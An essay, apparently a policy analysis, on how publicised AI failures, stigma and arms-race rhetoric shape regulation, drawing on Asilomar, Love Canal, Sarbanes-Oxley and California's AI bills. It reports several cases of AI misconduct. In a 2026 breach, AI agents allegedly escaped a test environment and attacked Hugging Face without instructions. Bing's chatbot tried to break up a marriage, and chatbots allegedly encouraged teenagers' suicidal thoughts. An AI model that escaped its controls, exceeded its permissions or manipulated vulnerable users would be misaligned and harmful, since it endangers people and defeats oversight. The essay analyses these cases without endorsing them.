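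In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on rules to replace the pause. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Riskier ones needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few had to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much American research, turned these principles into conditions for its grants.

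The warning did cause some alarm. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents then questioned experts on both sides and recommended letting the work continue with extra precautions. Meanwhile, researchers tested the original fear by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the virus much less infectious in that form than on its own. The Institutes began to relax their rules in 1979. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and it soon became an ordinary medicine.

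Asilomar did not protect genetic engineering from stigma everywhere, as the European rejection of GM food shows. But the biologists' warning did not make it disreputable in medicine, where patients with diabetes could see what engineered insulin did for them. The biologists had also named specific experiments and explained how each could become acceptable, which may have helped, because a careful biologist could support the pause without being ashamed of her profession.

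A similar pause would be harder for AI developers. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, most relied on public grants, and they had no products to sell. Biologists could also test the feared danger on mice, while a test that shows today's AI model is safe may reveal little about next year's. The pause also did not bind anyone determined to ignore it. The Soviet Union was secretly setting up a biological weapons programme at the time, and its scientists went on to use genetic engineering in it.

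### Choosing something narrow enough

Crootof combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts to identify twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. They include a clear and narrow scope, violations that others can detect, and another way of doing the weapon's job. It also helps if the weapon is ineffective or not yet in service. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions, while autonomous weapons clearly met one, an active public campaign. A list this long, drawn from a few bans, could fit some of them by luck. But Crootof published it in 2015, and the talks on autonomous weapons since then have gone much as it implies.

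General AI looks even harder to ban or stigmatise than autonomous weapons. Companies want it because it would be useful for almost everything, so there is no obvious substitute. People don't agree on where today's models end and general AI begins, and outsiders can't see what a company is training. Cloning and blinding lasers were easier targets because they were narrow and few people needed them. So a stigma narrow enough to last would probably not cover the general AI that Miller wants to stop.

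Advocates could still try to stigmatise a particular practice. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, and nuclear war already horrified people. The agreement's weakness is that violations would be hard to detect, since neither country can easily inspect the other's launch systems.

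Campaigners could possibly target a practice closer to the failures of 2026, which is testing agents' hacking skills, with safeguards reduced, on computers with any connection to the internet. The breach at Hugging Face gives them a harm to point to, and developers could run many of these tests on sealed networks instead. Campaigners would have to decide whether to allow exceptions, because the UK's AI Security Institute has itself run such a test with open internet access. Outsiders might never learn of a violation unless an agent escaped or an employee spoke up. This stigma wouldn't prevent anyone from building general AI, but engineers could support it without giving up their careers, and the careful ones would have a reason to stay and enforce it.

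## Do public failures lead to effective rules?

Stigma influences only people who mind being shunned, but a law can also bind those who don't. Advocates of a law often hope that it will result from a "focusing event", a term the political scientist Thomas Birkland did much to define. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. The public learns of it at about the same time as officials, so officials can't settle the matter quietly first.

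In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to his article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. They can also lead groups to organise, either to bring the issue to a wider audience or to contain it.

A change in the law is less certain. In a lecture on disasters that had changed policy, Birkland left out hurricanes because he knew of only one, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much as the disasters he discussed. Hurricanes kill people and get heavy news coverage, so a lack of attention can't explain their weaker influence. Part of Birkland's explanation is that earthquakes have an established community of engineers and geologists who want stricter building codes and know what to put in them, whereas after a hurricane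 most people want money to rebuild.

Sometimes an accident ends a long deadlock. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed a law that set out who pays and required new tankers to have double hulls.

Attention to one danger can also weaken protection against another. The Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises a paper on Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The paper found that the focus on homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had eroded the government's ability to manage natural disasters. The profile also describes Birkland's 2006 book, *Lessons of Disaster*, which argues that governments learn by accumulating experience over several disasters. If so, an event that seems to change nothing may still make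 a law more likely after the next one.

### Laws made in alarm

Some scholars think that the laws such events produce are often bad. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Suppose one resident blames a rash on a chemical dump. Her neighbours know little about chemicals, so they take her worry as evidence, and their worry then becomes evidence for people in the next street. Anyone with doubts keeps quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an "availability cascade" and people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

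Their main example is Love Canal in New York State, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The local government later built a school and more than 200 houses beside it. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read alarming newspaper stories and organised her neighbours. Governor Hugh Carey, who was seeking re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Two years later, after a leaked and flawed study of chromosome damage made the front page of the *New York Times*, President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more.

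That year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. But several later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that the government would have saved far more lives by spending the same money on problems such as smoking and poor diet.

Later research is more favourable to Superfund. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared births within two kilometres of a site with births slightly further away, before and after the clean-up, and found that cleaning up a site reduced birth defects nearby by roughly 20 to 25%. This doesn't show that Love Canal itself was dangerous, or that Superfund was the best use of the money. But a campaign can exaggerate the danger of its leading case and still produce a law that protects people elsewhere,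 as Nader's did with the Corvair.

A second example, the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, is more damaging to the case for acting quickly. All 230 people on board died, and many Americans suspected a bomb or a missile. Within 45 days a White House commission had proposed extra security against terrorism, and President Clinton soon signed most of its proposals into law, at a direct cost of about $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein warn that delays from the added security might cause deaths by leading some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

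In 2000 investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had probably exploded. The fast response to public alarm had addressed the wrong cause. Regulators didn't require airlines to make the tanks less flammable until 2008, twelve years after the crash.

Campaigners can also start a cascade on purpose. In 1989 an environmental group claimed that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. It planned to repeat the message in so many outlets that no ordinary consumer could miss it. By the time the government revised its own estimate from one in 111,000 to one in 250,000, shops and schools had removed apples, and growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million. Some scientists still defended the warning, and Kuran and Sunstein concede that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

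### Remedies already on the shelf

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* explains why a crisis might produce a poor law even when the danger is real. Legislators want to be re-elected, and doing something is easier to explain to anxious voters than waiting. They must act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt existing proposals, often written for a different problem.

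Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. It required company boards to have independent audit committees, and executives to vouch for their companies' internal controls. Reformers had wanted such measures for years, but Romano found little evidence that they improved companies' performance or prevented audit failures. Her verdict is contested. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed a decade of research and found that financial reporting had improved, although they couldn't establish how much of the improvement the Act had caused.

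A legislature can also leave difficult decisions to regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis, required regulators to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies. A year later, they had missed 104 deadlines for the rules. Romano suggests that delegating suits legislators, who can take credit if the rules work and blame the regulators if they don't. She proposes that crisis laws should expire unless legislators renew them, and that regulators should be able to grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale.

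Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that crisis laws have flaws but thinks the alternative is usually no reform at all. He argues that banks prevail in ordinary times because they are few, rich and well organised, while the many scattered investors each have little reason to lobby. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise everyone else. Once the crisis passes, the banks regain their influence, regulators enforce the new law half-heartedly, and legislators begin to dismantle it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

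Romano therefore thinks bad rules last too long, whereas Coffee thinks good ones don't last long enough. Both can cite the same events. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's more expensive requirements, which is very slow if the requirement was a mistake and an example of erosion if it wasn't. Coffee (2018) later found that American financial law had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. Legislators had even weakened the requirement for banks to test whether they could survive a crisis, which he thought might have been the most useful part of Dodd-Frank.

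Coffee's account applies easily to AI catastrophe. He calls the danger of a collapse of the whole financial system a "political orphan", because even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks to protect lending and jobs. The people who might die in an AI catastrophe are as scattered as investors, and many of them like AI products or own shares in the companies that make them.

### The charge of technopanic

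The pessimistic view has also been popular with opponents of strict AI regulation. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that extreme language about AI can lead policymakers to adopt rules that prevent useful innovation. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense reaction to a new technology by the public, politicians and academics. Its signs include religious imagery, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their drawbacks.

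Most of Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' examples are warnings of extinction, but they trace the change in tone partly to a product failure. In February 2023 a *New York Times* columnist described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a company would normally fix such a bug and apologise to the customer, but this one had become one of the newspaper's most-read stories. Open letters about existential risk followed that spring, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe news outlets competing to publish the most outlandish headline.

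They grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. But their definition of a technopanic also covers an intense reaction to a real danger, so the label doesn't settle whether the resulting rule is bad. To judge that, we have to look at the rules themselves, and by late 2026 California had several that followed different kinds of warning.

### Chatbots and teenage suicide

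In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The same week, the company announced a pop-up message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. After two Texas families also sued in December, it introduced a separate model for teenagers.

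The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, at least where the alleged fault lay in its design. The ruling gave other families some reason to think they could also succeed.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility but acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month after the lawsuit, it introduced controls that let parents restrict a teenager's account and warn them if the system detects acute distress.

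Character.AI made its largest change in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits, and the day before, senators from both parties had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

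The companies had private reasons to act, including the cost of losing in court, and the families could have sued without much publicity. But other parents learned from the publicity that they could bring such a claim, and politicians had named victims to cite. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. They were much like the organisers in Coffee's account, except that they took on the work of organising out of grief.

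### What SB 243 requires

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. The state senator Steve Padilla had introduced it a year earlier, after Garcia's lawsuit, and the legislature passed it two weeks after the Raines sued. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Chatbots that only handle customer service are exempt. An operator must:

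- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors.

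Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

Some of this supports Romano. California had required certain bots to identify themselves since 2019, under a law about sales and elections, so lawmakers already had a disclosure rule to draw on. The disclosure duty also fits the Setzer case badly. The *New York Times* reported that he knew the character wasn't a real person, and the app displayed a notice that everything it said was made up. The suicide procedure responds much more closely to what the families alleged. It also protects adults, which matters because four of the seven further lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned suicides, and three of the four people who died were adults.

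Other changes fit Coffee's account better. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards designed to keep people using a chatbot and required companies to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators removed both provisions. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support because it considered the final bill too weak.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots handled millions of American conversations about suicide or self-harm badly in 2025, so Padilla's bill is not a clear case of alarm over a trivial risk. But nobody knows how many deaths chatbots contribute to, or how many they prevent by listening to people who would have told nobody else. A legislator would find it hard to ask about the prevented deaths in front of a bereaved parent, and Kuran and Sunstein worry about this kind of silence. A nervous company could satisfy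 its lawyers by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, and some users might then lose help they valued.

### Whether the rules work

There is no good evidence yet that SB 243 has reduced harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's responses about self-harm had already improved greatly by the end of 2025, before the law took effect. OpenAI may have worked faster because it expected regulation, but better models, the lawsuits and bad press could each have led to the improvement.

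The annual reports won't settle the question either. If a company's chatbot refers users to a crisis line 10,000 times one year and 20,000 times the next, it may have become better at recognising distress, more distressed people may have used it, or it may have started referring more people who aren't in distress. The count also leaves out people whom the chatbot should have referred but didn't, and it doesn't show whether anyone called.

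A better test would use scripted conversations, some very long, in which a simulated user shows signs of distress at different points. Researchers could run the same scripts on several companies' chatbots every few months, as Raji and Buolamwini did with photographs, and ask clinicians to judge the answers without knowing which company or date they came from. This would still measure only the chatbots' answers, not what happens to users. Comparing suicide rates in California and other states would probably fail, because companies tend to change a product for the whole country at once and suicide has many other causes.

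### Laws against a future catastrophe

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, relied much less on past failures. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to prevent advanced AI from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, for example by helping someone attack a power grid. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply.

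The legislature passed the bill despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended openness about safety practices, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

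Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, protects employees who raise concerns and requires reports of serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The new law has no general duty to prevent catastrophic harm, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits.

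Newsom said he vetoed the earlier bill because it applied only to the largest models, but SB 53 has the same limit. Companies' opposition had eased as the requirements became lighter, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. This suggests the burden on companies mattered at least as much as the governor's stated reason, although he could also say he had followed his experts' advice.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom made a similar choice about chatbots, signing SB 243 and vetoing a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day.

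| Bill | Harm its supporters stressed | Main demand on companies | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Future catastrophe | Take reasonable care to prevent it; outside audits; ability to shut models down | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Future catastrophe | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Signed, September 2025 |
| AB 1064 | Harm to children | Keep companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms | Vetoed, October 2025 |
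| SB 243 | Suicide and other harm to children | Disclosure, break reminders and a procedure for users at risk | Signed, October 2025 |

Four bills and one governor are too few to support a general conclusion about politics. Still, Newsom vetoed the stricter bill despite the deaths of children and the grief of their parents, while warnings about a disaster that had not happened were enough to produce a modest law. A public failure was therefore neither necessary for regulation nor sufficient for strong regulation. The bills also count against the technopanic argument, at least in California, since years of alarming rhetoric led mainly to a duty to publish documents.

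Stricter rules might not have prevented the failures of 2026 either. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI's reviewers did stop the training run from which an agent allegedly escaped that September, but they took two hours, which was too slow. An outside auditor might have noticed that nothing stopped the run automatically, but only if they had checked for that.

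### Washington after the agent breaches

The breach at Hugging Face had many features of a focusing event, being sudden, alarming and known to the public within days. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. But President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

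Those promises closely resemble the remedies in Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress designed to stop companies from falsifying their accounts. They could still help, because an auditor who reports to the board could tell directors about escapes that engineers had played down. But an accountant checks a company's books against agreed standards, and nobody has agreed on what a safe test environment for AI agents should look like. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, breaks no law.

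The incident practices that federal agencies published in October are voluntary too. Legal compulsion has come mainly from the states, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing law. A court could order changes at one company much sooner than Congress could write rules for all of them. But the judge would have to rule on the facts of that case, and other developers could continue as before until someone sued them.

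The breaches may still lead to a federal law. Congress passed a drug law three months after the thalidomide story broke, but took 17 months to pass an oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the members elected in November will have to start again. By then the breaches will be almost six months old, and supporters of a law may need another event to revive interest.

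The difference between the breach and the suicides is probably due largely to the victims. Hugging Face was a company that could look after itself, and the breach physically hurt nobody. Parents worry about their own children and don't need a theory of AI to understand the danger. Child safety has also carried more weight in Washington. It was one of the main arguments against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. When Trump ordered officials to challenge such laws that December, he exempted child protection from the national legislation he asked them to draft.

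Advocates who fear loss of control could win allies, and perhaps a law, by publicising harm to children instead. But SB 243's break reminders wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment. A broader bill could address both concerns, though it would also give opponents more to object to. It could, for instance, require outside tests of how chatbots treat distressed users and how agents behave when nothing indicates that they are being monitored.

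### Using accidents to win a ban

If only a serious accident can persuade governments to ban dangerous AI research, preventing smaller accidents might make a catastrophe more likely. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise this possibility in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). One way they consider for humanity to survive advanced AI is a "cultural plateau", in which societies ban research that would make AI dangerously capable and keep enforcing the ban. Safety work may make such a ban less likely by making AI reliable enough for the public to stay complacent. The alternative they describe is to let accidents happen and use one of them, or a near miss, as a warning shot.

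In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred call the two approaches "accident prevention" and "accident leveraging", and criticise the second. Their ethical objection is that it exposes people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They think the original proposal contains no argument that this is permissible.

Their first practical objection is that nobody can choose the size of the accident. Companies can call a small one a technical fault and promise to fix it. A very large one might come too late for any ban to help. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control. If advocates were known to have done nothing to prevent an accident, they would also find it hard to use it convincingly.

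The breach of 2026 weakens one of these objections, because a warning shot did come, and OpenAI called it that. It strengthens another, because the company also presented the breach as a set of security problems with a list of repairs, much as Sterri and Skjelbred predicted, and the main federal response was a voluntary accord. Someone who still favours leveraging could answer that the accident wasn't bad enough, but that makes the ethical objection more serious, because the strategy would then depend on people getting hurt.

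Even setting ethics aside, allowing accidents in order to win a ban works only if accidents make a ban much more likely and safety work achieves very little. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a ban and 2% with one, and the chance of a ban is 5%. The overall risk is then 9.6%. If advocates stop preventing accidents, the chance of a ban might triple to 15%, but neglecting safety might also raise the risk without a ban to 11%. The overall risk would then be slightly higher, at 9.65%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small loss of safety can cancel a large gain in political support, even without counting the people harmed in the accidents.

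Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build support for a ban from anger over job losses. They argue that mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch and that trade unions could coordinate across borders. They also suggest that in the short run advocates might oppose policies that soften the effects of automation, because workers who are not badly hurt won't mobilise. This plan has some of the same faults. It would let people suffer for an uncertain benefit, and they concede that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

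They also worry that if jobs disappear slowly, workers will blame themselves for failing to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest that many people already think this way, since participants saw protecting their jobs as their own responsibility. The plan may also need secrecy, because one group would have to speed up automation while another told workers it was on their side. Workers would stop trusting the second group if they found out about the first.

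Publicising failures doesn't require any of this. Garcia and the Raines publicised deaths that had already happened and asked companies to prevent more. An advocate can work to stop AI agents from escaping and still use the next escape to argue for a law. If her safety work succeeded, she would have fewer accidents to point to, but people would have more reason to believe her when one happened.

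## Does warning about AI start or speed up a race?

A warning about AI can make some people want more AI. A government told that AI could help attackers shut down a power grid may decide to get such AI before its enemies do, and an investor told that general AI could transform the world may want a share in it. In these cases, the warning speeds up a race by advertising how powerful the technology is. Rivalry can also prevent a warning from leading to regulation, as when opponents of a safety rule say that it would let China win. Advocates can reduce the advertising effect by choosing their words carefully, but they have much less control over the argument about China, which opponents could make whatever advocates published.

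### A letter about uranium

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. It said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard feared that Germany would get the bomb first and wanted the American government to support research. Germany never came close to building one, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the fear of a German bomb partly excused it.

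The letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which started with $6,000 for materials and made slow progress for two years. The American project grew quickly only from late 1941, after British scientists had independently calculated that a bomb was feasible. Without the letter, the United States would probably have built the bomb anyway, perhaps somewhat later. But even a delay of a few months could have mattered, because the war with Japan might have ended before the bomb was ready.

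Silence about fission research would not have kept other countries from noticing its military potential. In spring 1939 Szilard asked French physicists not to publish measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. They published, and within days two German scientists wrote to their war ministry about nuclear explosives. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

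### Warnings and the founding of AI companies

The early warnings about AI are closer to a backfire, because the people who gave them did not want companies to race to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for about twenty years that an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

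Altman was needling a critic, so his remark is not strong evidence on its own. But older evidence supports part of it. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

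A few years later, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's rapid progress left to found Anthropic, which is now one of its main competitors. The founders of both companies took the danger of advanced AI seriously and feared that someone less careful would build it first.

AI would have attracted plenty of money without the warnings. By 2015 Google, Facebook and Baidu all had large AI laboratories, because neural networks had become good at recognising images and speech. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. But Google was reluctant to release its chatbots and hurried to do so only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The founding of OpenAI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, perhaps by a year or two, though this is a guess. The same warnings led some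 people to work on AI safety who would otherwise have done something else, and it's hard to say which effect was larger.

### What a product failure tells a rival

Yudkowsky was describing a hypothetical machine of enormous power. Most publicised failures involve much less impressive systems, such as a program that misreads faces or a self-driving bus that hits a wall. Reports of these failures make AI look risky without giving militaries a reason to compete for it.

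The breach at Hugging Face is different because the failure showed that OpenAI's agents were good at hacking. A foreign intelligence service could read the reports and decide that it needed similar agents. But it could learn much the same from AI companies, which publicise what their models can do and sell access to many of them. People learn most from a warning when they know little beforehand, as in 1939, when few officials had heard of fission. By 2026, hardly any government still had to learn from an incident database that AI was powerful.

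Successes probably advertise AI's power better than failures do. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's top player of Go, a board game with a long history in China. Two months later, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. DeepMind publicised AlphaGo's victories as a triumph, and commentators often compare them to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

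How advocates describe a breach also matters. Saying "AI can now break into any company" makes agents sound like a weapon worth having. Reporting that hundreds of agents attacked a firm without instructions to do so makes them sound like a weapon that might not obey orders, though a confident government might still think its own engineers could fix that.

Theories about superintelligence seem to have influenced governments more than product failures have. According to Transformer, people around the Biden administration came to believe that general AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Many of these ideas came from earlier writing about AI catastrophe. In October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, whose work helped lead to the restrictions, had earlier studied existential risk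 at Oxford. For an official who held these beliefs, the danger to humanity was also a reason to stay ahead of China.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the organisations in this story. Officials also had ordinary military motives for the restrictions, and meant them to slow China down, not to speed up American laboratories. Even so, the story is better evidence than the Einstein letter that people trying to prevent a catastrophe can contribute to a rivalry between states.

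Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the harsher accusation that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use talk of an arms race and existential risk to hurry unreliable AI into military use, under weaker safety standards than other dangerous technology has to meet. They point out that the Cold War, a real arms race, did not require weaker standards. During that period Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb, pioneered the formal analysis of nuclear risk. For nuclear power he recommended a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of the risks people accept in daily life. He also thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. The accusation fits companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, but not the groups that are suing in San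 Francisco to halt development.

### Rivalry as an argument against rules

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the country that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes him and argues that talk of an AI arms race itself creates new risks. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful debate look like a waste of time and cooperation look naive. An actual race adds the danger that developers will neglect safety to save time, or that the rivalry will lead to conflict. If one company or country wins, it may end up with too much power.

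Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that warnings of extinction distract from present harm and encourage talk of a race. It argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to control it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. *Nature and the machines* replies that the journal failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. If the danger is real, people who stop mentioning it to avoid a race also give up the chance to prevent it.

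The history of lobbying suggests that opponents of regulation can appeal to a race with China without relying on warnings of extinction or believing in superintelligence. At a 2018 Senate hearing after a scandal over users' personal data, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. The administration's AI plan began by announcing a race for "global dominance", even though Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that general AI was imminent a harmful distraction.

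Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, asks whether a country that gives up safety rules to win the race gets anything in return. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails in three ways:

- A lead doesn't last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Clear rules often help companies to innovate, because they reduce uncertainty.
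- Deregulation makes a country less secure, because it helps dangerous capabilities reach hostile states and terrorists, and in the long run it could lead countries to deploy AI that nobody can control.

The claim about innovation is the weakest, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and telling a car maker to reduce exhaust fumes is different from telling a laboratory to delay its next model. The claim about leads is stronger, and a Lawfare article adds that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. But a few months' lead could matter a great deal if a country could use its AI to improve the next version faster than its rival could catch up.

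### A race between two developers

An invented example shows why two developers might race even if both would be better off holding back. If neither races, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins 100 and the other loses 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 100 or losing 40, for an average of 30. But whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* of an accident that takes 200 from each developer.

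Racing together is therefore worth 30 − 200*p* to each developer, so both would prefer joint restraint if the risk were above 15%. A developer that races alone expects 100 − 200*p*, so it gains as long as the risk is below 50%. At a risk of 30%, each developer loses 30 on average if both race and nothing if both hold back, but either could expect to gain 40 by breaking an agreement to hold back.

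Above 50%, neither developer has a reason to start a race, but each would still join one, because a developer that holds back while its rival races loses 40 without preventing the accident. An agreement not to race could then last, but only if each developer trusted the other to keep it.

Now suppose that a warning about AI's power convinces both developers that the prize is 200.

| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 200 |
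|---|---|---|
| Both prefer joint restraint to joint racing if the risk is above | 15% | 40% |
| A developer gains by racing alone if the risk is below | 50% | 100% |

A warning usually changes beliefs about the risk too. Suppose the developers first believe the prize is 100 and the risk is 10%, which makes racing together worth 10 to each. If a warning raises their estimate of the risk to 30% without changing the prize they expect, racing together is worth −30, and both would welcome an enforceable agreement. But if the warning also doubles the prize they expect, racing together is worth 20, more than before the warning.

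This gives advocates a reason to publicise failures that show a lack of control but not much power. It's hard to warn about superintelligence without drawing attention to its power, because its power is what makes it dangerous.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, an accident is equally likely whether one developer races or both do. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made the opposite assumption in Time in 2023. She imagined people on thin ice who could all reach riches if they stepped carefully. One of them considers sprinting because Bob might sprint, and he expects to be more careful than Bob. But if each extra sprinter makes the ice more likely to break, he can be better off walking even if Bob sprints.

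Suppose each racer has an independent 20% chance of causing an accident, and each developer loses 1,000 if one happens. With two racers, the risk is 36%. A developer loses 330 on average if it joins a rival's race and 240 if it holds back. It loses 100 on average if it races alone, so a selfish developer would hold back whatever its rival did. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on Grace's blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a game in which going fast is the best selfish strategy. A warning could therefore end a race if it convinced developers that an accident would be bad enough and that their own haste made one more likely.

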